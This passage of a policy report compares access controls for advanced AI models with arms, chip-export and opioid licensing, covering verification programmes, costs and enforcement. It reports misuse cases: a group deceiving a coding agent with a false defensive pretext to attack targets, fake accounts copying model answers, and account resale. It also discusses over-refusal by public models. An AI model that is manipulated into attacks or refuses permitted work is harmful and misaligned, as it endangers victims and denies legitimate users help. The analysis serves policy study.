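A verified firm may use the model only on its own systems unless it gets a second approval for each product or service it sells. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff do the work and the customer receives only a finished result, and for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic may remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

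This is a licence for deployers, much like the one ControlAI proposed for applications, but run by a company. It also precisely defines the promise not to re-export, which the arms trade often failed to do.

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic considers the risk greatest when a user talks to the model directly, because a malicious user can steer it. If the user can get only a suggested patch or an alert, the risk is much lower, and Anthropic can serve far more people without vetting each one as closely. In its product Claude Security, for example, a customer selects code, Mythos scans it in the background, and the customer gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes.

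Restricting the answer reduces the need to judge the person, but does not remove it. A list of flaws in widely used software would help an attacker as well as the software's maintainer, so the arrangement still depends on customers scanning only code they own.

### OpenAI's blue and red tiers

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Access, previously called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Stack reported that Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red allows offensive testing with models trained for that purpose. Every Red organisation needs further approval to use the strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts connections only from approved internet addresses.

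An individual applicant goes through these steps, according to OpenAI and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*:

1. Take out an eligible paid plan.
2. Switch on extra account security and register a physical security key, a small device that the user must have to hand when signing in.
3. Pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check.
4. Wait for OpenAI to review the request.

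The security key, unlike the ID check, stops a thief who has stolen a verified researcher's password from signing in. It doesn't stop a researcher from sharing answers or lying about the work. Organisations apply separately and describe the security work they want to support. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidance listed its criteria as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. These criteria leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment.

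OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a decision or tell a refused applicant which check failed. Members who disable the extra security can lose their approval, and then have to apply again even if they turn it back on. OpenAI once found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them or say how many accounts there were.

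OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work together with other safeguards. OpenAI also lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own products, so the partners take over some of the know-your-customer work.

### Biology

The biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation applying to its programme to show who its representative is, that the representative has authority to apply, and that the research fits the institution's mission. The organisation must commit to having channels for reporting misconduct, controls on rogue insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse or break-in to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the customer must cover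 certain legal costs if somebody misuses its login. GPT-Rosalind, a more capable biology model, has a separate application.

This makes the university or drug company responsible for controlling its own staff's access. But the institution has a reason not to report a breach, since it could lose access if it did.

Anthropic offers Mythos to biologists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which came later than the cybersecurity scheme. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would be limited to Opus models for the time being, because its public Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development queries. It also said it was working with the US government on access for professionals. In the personal essay *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, Willems points out that such blocks take the strongest tools away from the fields where they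 might be most useful. Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks.

### What the companies publish about mistakes

The two companies' guides give no totals for applicants, approvals or refusals. Most published figures concern size and speed, such as Glasswing's roughly 200 members and the two-day target. In an earlier version of its guide, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants incorrectly, but did not estimate how many.

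Individual complaints can't show how often these checks make mistakes. One security researcher wrote on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that they had passed the company's identity check and still been refused. The researcher said Anthropic had verified them at once. Either company could have been right, or the difference might have come from a software fault, as the researcher suspected.

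Anthropic publishes figures on the benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found another 5,500 by October, and the company rates more than 33,000 flaws as critical or high severity. It believes the true impact is at least five times greater, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Like nearly every figure about these programmes, these come from the company that controls access. A regulator could reasonably also ask how many people applied, how many were refused, and how many refusals the company reversed.

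### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The regulator's provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national office. Although the Chinese word for this process means "filing", a service can't lawfully open to the public until officials accept it, so it's a licence by the definition used here.

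A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has filed goes through a lighter process, registration, at the provincial office. The app must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services and registered 105 apps. By November 2025, the totals were 611 services and 306 apps. Registrations grew faster than filings, as one would expect if most new entrants prefer to build on an approved model.

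A 2024 technical standard sets out how applicants should test a model before filing. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. The 5 percent figure is a published limit on wrongful refusals, which the American programmes lack, but it covers questions the model refuses to answer, not applicants who are turned down. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them.

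The measures set no deadline for a decision, and companies generally have to allow several months. The lighter route is faster, but it relies on the existing assessment of the model, so an error in that assessment carries over to every app built on the model.

The scheme has two larger gaps in preventing catastrophic misuse. Its tests mostly cover the content of answers, including political content, rather than the ability to break into computers. The measures also apply to services offered to the public in China, so they exempt companies that use a model internally and don't control what happens to an open-weight model after people abroad download it. However, Chinese services must verify their users' real identity, usually through a phone number, so a banned user would need another registered number to regain access.

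### False stories, false accounts and resale

The leaks that AI companies have disclosed fall into a few types.

| Type | Disclosed case | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told its coding agent it was doing defensive testing | About 30 targets, a few successful break-ins |
| False accounts used to copy answers | Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026 | About 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges |
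| Copying of a model's reasoning | OpenAI blocked a coordinated campaign and closed the accounts | No total in press reports |
| Resale and sharing | Users reported that OpenAI had closed many such accounts in November 2026 | No confirmed total |

In the first case, from September 2025, the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The case is a warning for Defense Access, whose applicants also describe their work as defensive, although verified applicants at least have to give their real identities.

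In the second case, 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could reach that in a few months, so a limit on individual accounts might have caught nobody. Anthropic had to look for accounts that behaved alike. A rule of one account per verified person would make this kind of copying much harder, since the developers doing the copying would have needed thousands of people's documents. OpenAI already has such a rule for customers who go through its identity check, but most users never do.

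Reselling access to an AI model resembles a pharmacy supplying another dealer. The buyer reaches the model through the reseller's account, so the company sees only the reseller. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, collected complaints from users whose accounts had disappeared in early November. Many had sold free credits, shared a subscription or used software that turned one login into a service for others, but some said they had done none of these things. OpenAI had not commented on the closures at the time, so any explanation is a guess, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) also described the reports as unverified.

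At the start of November the company began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, which makes false accounts more expensive. New usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November, added a licence for resellers by requiring them to get approval. The policies also restricted the use of its models' answers to train substitutes.

Honest users also get banned. OpenAI had earlier closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), but apologised and restored it eleven days later. Ordinary customers can appeal through a link in the ban email, but some of those affected in November said they had received no email.

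### Open-weight models as the way around

Someone who can't pass any of these checks can download a model instead. The best evidence on what they would lose is a joint test from July 2026, described by Woodward and Rogoyski. The British and American governments' AI institutes compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the leading closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
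|---|---|---|
| Took full control by exploiting recent flaws in a browser engine, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the right-hand column is closer to what a verified user gets than to what the public gets. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI has refused might therefore find this open model more useful than the ordinary versions of better closed models.

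The gap is widest for the hardest task. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts on the simulated network would succeed at least once in seven about half the time. A real company might notice the first few failures, and ten attempts are too few to give a reliable rate. But repeated attempts are cheap. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at about £65 for the models it tested in early 2026. Repetition helps less with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 never took full control.

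In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the leaders by months. The National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack, and the open-weight Kimi K3 completed about half of a similar one in July. If the two tests are comparable, Kimi K3 was at most about half a year behind. The leading models have improved since then. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent, up from its predecessor's 78.3 percent.

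Restricting access to the most capable models therefore gives defenders time to prepare for whatever open models can't yet do. Anthropic described Glasswing as a chance for defenders to fix flaws before attackers have similar models. The 129,000 flaws found suggest that defenders used that time, but Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI is now finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If repairs take longer than open models take to catch up, early access will have been much less useful.

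Access checks may also lead honest users to switch to open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to keep open-weight models as a hedge, because the June order showed that the US government can cut off access within days. A hospital in an allied country that follows this advice will run a model that nobody monitors.

Willems concludes that, although unlicensed models exist, raising the effort needed to do harm still prevents some of it, because not every reckless person is determined. For those who are, he points to controls on materials and equipment, such as the duty of American chemical suppliers to report suspicious purchases of certain drug ingredients. These controls work better against biological and chemical weapons than against hacking, which requires little beyond a computer.

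### A verified user and a registered prescriber

Both have proved their identity and profession to get something the public can't freely have. They differ mostly in who has power over them.

| | Registered prescriber | Verified AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | The AI company, with the US government for the top tier of Mythos |
| Losing access | Usually notice and the chance of a hearing first | At the company's discretion |
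| What the supervisor can see | The drug, dose, date and patient | Prompts and answers, unless the customer is exempt |
| Who else can see the record | Other prescribers, pharmacists and the police | Normally only the company |

A prescriber decides what drugs someone else may have, and a pharmacist can question that decision. A verified AI user requests access for themselves, and the same company approves them, sells them the service and judges their conduct. Because the company fills the roles of both the DEA and the pharmacy, it has much better information than either, but also a commercial reason to avoid cutting off a large customer.

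An AI company's ban on a user applies only to its own services, whereas a doctor who loses a DEA registration can't prescribe controlled drugs anywhere in the United States.

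## Who pays for licensing and enforcement

American taxpayers pay the officials who review export licences, while the doctors, pharmacies and drug companies that the DEA supervises pay for that supervision. Both regulators are short of staff. Firms that apply for licences and wait for an answer, along with their customers, bear much of the remaining cost.

### Staff at the Commerce bureau

GAO found in a 2025 workforce audit that the Bureau of Industry and Security grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American networks and cars, which is separate from export control. The enforcement unit grew from 171 positions to 247. The unit that reviews licence applications, and also writes the rules, went from 217 positions to 218, while the number of applications it processed each year rose by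 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, to 37,943. That is about 174 applications for each position, up from 114.

The bureau had no long-term staffing plan. It had drawn one up in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

The Defense, Energy and State departments bear part of the cost because they also review applications. The bureau kept some of its reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few of those departments' staff could open. Their reviewers sometimes recommended refusing an application just to trigger the dispute procedure, in which everyone gets to see the evidence.

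Nearly a fifth of the licensing unit's staff then left in about a year, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story published in Transport Topics. They included the director responsible for semiconductor licences and at least 15 licensing officers. A person familiar with the bureau said that many who left the agency were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

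Congress raised the bureau's budget to $235 million for fiscal 2026 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*), but most of the new money is for enforcement. For 2027 the bureau has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler wants the enforcement unit to grow from 299 positions to 669. Licensing would gain 38 positions, for engineers whose assessments would mainly support enforcement cases.

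The case for more investigators is strong. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* put the average agent's load at 26 cases and 19 leads, far above that at comparable agencies. But every new licence requirement, including the November 2026 rule on chips for five more countries, also creates applications for staff to review.

Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties in 2025 were about $324 million, more than two and a half times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget. But in 2024, the unit cost $86 million and penalties were only $16 million. The totals depend on a few large cases. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. A regulator that relied on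 fines would have an unsteady income and a reason to prefer large cases to routine checks that prevent violations.

### Waiting for a chip licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that it processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. Congress wants it to decide most applications within 30 days, and the legal benchmark is 90. Exporters report longer waits, with members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waiting an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship to allies such as Canada and Japan. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American technology exporters by the think tank CSIS, found that 56 percent reported average waits of more than 180 days and a third reported more than 300.

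These figures can all be accurate. The official average leaves out applications still pending at the bureau. Suppose 900 applications take 40 days each and another 100 are still undecided after 300 days. The average for finished applications is 40 days, but the average for all 1,000 is already 66 days and rising. The CSIS survey probably overstates the wait, since it had only 31 substantive answers and firms with bad experiences are more likely to reply.

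The official average had already risen from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024, so most of the increase came before the staff left. The departures may still have slowed the hardest cases. Bloomberg's sources also described a months-long pause in licensing in early 2025 and said Kessler had since insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. Kessler told staff there had been no pause. The person familiar with the bureau blamed the lower output partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications.

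That explains only part of the drop. Other sources said the number of licences processed fell by about 25 percent in 2025. If the bureau decided as many applications as it received in 2024, then for every 100 it received that year, it received 85 in 2025 and decided only 75, so the backlog grew by a tenth of a year's work at the 2024 rate.

The delays have held up AI chip sales that the government had said it wanted. In August 2025 they were holding up hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H20 chips for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Months after the White House cleared sales of the more powerful H200 to China, Nvidia hadn't sold one there. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* attributed this to slow processing, though Chinese officials' reluctance to let firms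 depend on American chips may also have contributed.

### Fees for doctors and taxes for exporters

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) funds its diversion programme with fees from the people and companies it licenses. The agency's *Registration and Reregistration Fees for Controlled Substance and List I Chemical Registrants* (2020) sets the annual fee at $3,699 for a drug manufacturer and $1,850 for a distributor, while a doctor or pharmacy pays $888 for three years. Since 1992 the law has required these fees to cover the programme's full cost. The American Medical Association sued over the first increase, and in 1995 an appeals court made the DEA explain what the fees paid for but confirmed that they had to cover the full cost.

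The programme collected over $1.8 billion in fees between 2022 and 2024, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). More than 94 percent came from those who prescribe, dispense or do research with controlled drugs. A manufacturer's registration costs about 12 times as much per year as a doctor's, although the manufacturer may sell millions of pills. Total fees depend on the number of licence holders, not the volume of drugs each one handles.

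In fiscal 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) spent $663 million from this account, more than three times the Commerce bureau's entire 2024 budget. Even so, it does not supervise doctors closely. Fewer than 700 investigators were responsible for over 1.9 million practitioners. If each investigator visited one practitioner every working day and did nothing else, visiting them all would take almost 11 years. The DEA schedules no routine investigations of doctors and relies on complaints and tips.

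The DEA also had 81 specialists processing applications, out of 100 approved positions. Over three years they handled about 672,000 applications, or roughly 11 per specialist per working day, and the computer system approved another 1.5 million renewals without human review. Officials could find no record of a risk assessment done before automatic approval began. The auditors checked 300 registered practitioners and found three with expired state licences. Eight had arrests and periods of probation on their state records, and specialists had referred only two of those eight to an investigator. The auditors didn't choose the 300 at random, so these rates can't be generalised to all doctors.

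Registrants' fees protected the programme from Congress's annual budget decisions, but not from a government-wide hiring freeze. In 2025 the freeze stopped it from filling vacancies that the fees already covered.

U.S. law bars the bureau from charging a fee to submit, process or consider an export licence application. But the government has arranged to earn money from some licensed sales through a 25 percent import duty on H200 chips bound for approved Chinese customers. The duty on a $1 billion order would be $250 million, more than the bureau's 2026 budget. This gives the government a financial incentive to approve sales, much as a pharmacy has one to fill prescriptions. A House bill, the *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act*, would ban fees connected with export licences and make the government return any it had collected.

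### Fee funding for an AI regulator

ControlAI suggests that its proposed regulator could charge the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does, and expects this to encourage prompt decisions. ControlAI does not estimate what the regulator would cost.

If an AI regulator cost $200 million a year, a little more than the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did in 2024, and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. That is small beside the cost of training a leading model. But each developer would also supply a tenth of the regulator's income, so refusing to license one might force the regulator to dismiss staff. The DEA loses only $296 a year when it revokes a doctor's registration, which is too little to influence the decision.

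Congress could avoid this by setting total fees in advance and dividing them among the firms that still hold licences, so that the regulator would lose no money by refusing a licence. Those firms would pay more whenever a rival lost its licence, but they would also gain its customers. Charging data centres according to their computing capacity would spread the cost over more payers, and the largest operators would pay the most.

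The DEA audit also shows a risk in ControlAI's plan to automatically approve applications that closely resemble licensed ones. Automatic approval saves staff time, but somebody still has to test a sample of the approvals, and the DEA had no standard process for doing that.

### What compliance costs firms

The Commerce bureau officially estimates that submitting an export licence application takes about half an hour. For the 30,500 applications in 2025, that comes to about 15,000 hours, or eight people working for a year. The estimate leaves out the work an exporter has to do first to classify its product and investigate the buyer. The bureau answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, more than one for each application.

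Chip exporters have more compliance work. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the January 2026 rule requires sellers to list intended remote users who are based, or have a parent company, in any of eight places, including China and Russia. Sellers must also verify the buyer's customer checks and physical security.

Delay probably costs firms more than paperwork does. A company that has borrowed at 8 percent to build $10 million of equipment pays nearly $400,000 in interest while it waits 180 days for a licence, and may lose the order as well. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China*, based on a July 2026 survey of 31 firms, puts the exports lost to licensing delays in the billions of dollars. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary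 in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that 82 percent in the same survey said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the delayed order.

If those firms are right, an American company loses the sale under the licence requirement and the Chinese buyer still gets the product. But the 82 percent represents at most 25 firms, all members of an association that exists to promote trade with China, and firms seeking faster approval have an incentive to describe their products as easy to replace.

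The cost estimates for AI rules date from 2021 and concern the EU's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring software but does not license developers. When the European Commission proposed the law, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's price in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a firm with a turnover of €10 million might pay up to €400,000.

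The Commission wanted its law to pass and the think tank opposed it, so each had a reason to choose assumptions that favoured its side. The gap between their estimates comes largely from one assumption. The €400,000 figure is an upper estimate for a firm that has to build a quality management system from nothing, and a firm that already has one would pay much less. Neither estimate is a good guide to the cost of licensing an advanced model, because licensing would involve far fewer firms and much more work for each.

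### Whether licensing favours large firms

Fixed costs weigh more on small firms. A compliance cost of €400,000 is 4 percent of turnover for a company with €10 million in turnover, but 0.04 percent for one with €1 billion. Staff who understand export law or AI testing are also a fixed cost, up to a point, and a large company can spread that cost over many products.

Access to officials also matters. When semiconductor companies complained about delays, Kessler told them to call him to get a licence approved, according to Bloomberg's sources. Nvidia can easily do that, but a start-up with one shipment may not know whom to call. Anthropic's verification programme similarly favours established firms, because a new security firm without accreditation can't show the required year-old business registration.

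The evidence from opioids points the other way, since independent pharmacies sold more of them than neighbouring chains under the same rules. Export controls have probably also cost Nvidia, one of the world's largest companies, more in lost sales than they have cost any small exporter.

The surveys of exporters don't establish whether licensing favours large firms. The CSIS survey received too few responses to compare groups of firms. The claim that it does is most convincing for application licences, where thousands of small deployers would each have to pay a similar cost to apply. It is weakest for training licences with thresholds high enough to exempt small firms. A charge that rises with revenue and a standard form that a small deployer can complete without a lawyer would reduce the disadvantage, but large firms would still benefit from knowing the officials.

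### What users pay

Companies would pay for identity checks, and users would spend time completing them. At Wybitul's estimate of less than $2 a check, a service with 100 million users would spend less than $200 million. If each check took ten minutes, those users would spend about 17 million hours in total, equivalent to more than 8,000 people working full time for a year. The AI driver's licence would take each user at least five hours, for a total of at least 500 million hours, or about 250,000 people working full time for a year. These hours wouldn't appear in any agency's budget, just as the hours doctors spend searching prescription databases don't appear in the DEA's.

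Checking only people who want the most sensitive answers would take far less time. If 100,000 professionals each spent five hours gathering certificates and references, they would spend 500,000 hours in total.

The loss of privacy is harder to price. Besides the risk of surveillance, a thief or a court might obtain the records that link people's names to their questions. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in connection with age checks. Companies can reduce the risk by having a separate firm check the document and pass on only the result. But that firm then becomes a target, and anyone investigating misuse still needs a way to link the name to the account.

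Some people can't pass a check no matter how long they spend on it. A self-taught security researcher may have no certificate, and a rule based on nationality can exclude someone with perfect credentials, as the June 2026 order did. An employer can vouch for its staff, but students, freelancers and people between jobs have nobody to vouch for them.

A company that refuses a researcher might lose only a subscription of $100 a month, while the researcher loses a project. Wrongly approving an attacker, however, could ruin the company's reputation. The company therefore has a reason to refuse small customers it has doubts about, though it has a commercial interest in approving large ones. A licensing authority could counter the incentive to refuse by requiring companies to offer an independent review of refusals, but that wouldn't help people who read the requirements and never applied.

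The table shows how the four systems divide the work, with AI services as they stood in the United States in late 2026.

| | Who screens | Who inspects | Who pays | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Officials judge the buyer's certificate | A few exporting governments visit after delivery | The exporting government pays for most checks | A buyer that breaks its promise may lose future licences |
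| AI chips | Sellers question buyers before officials review applications | Commerce officers visit a tiny share of buyers | Taxpayers fund the officials while firms fund their own checks | Exporters face penalties for sales they knew were illegal |
| Opioids | Distributors, doctors and pharmacists judge each customer | DEA investigators visit doctors mainly after complaints | Doctors and pharmacies pay most of the fees | Registrants face penalties for ignoring warning signs |
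| AI services | The AI company checks its own customers | The AI company reviews its own logs | The company pays in money and users pay in time and privacy | Courts have not settled how developers, deployers and users share liability |
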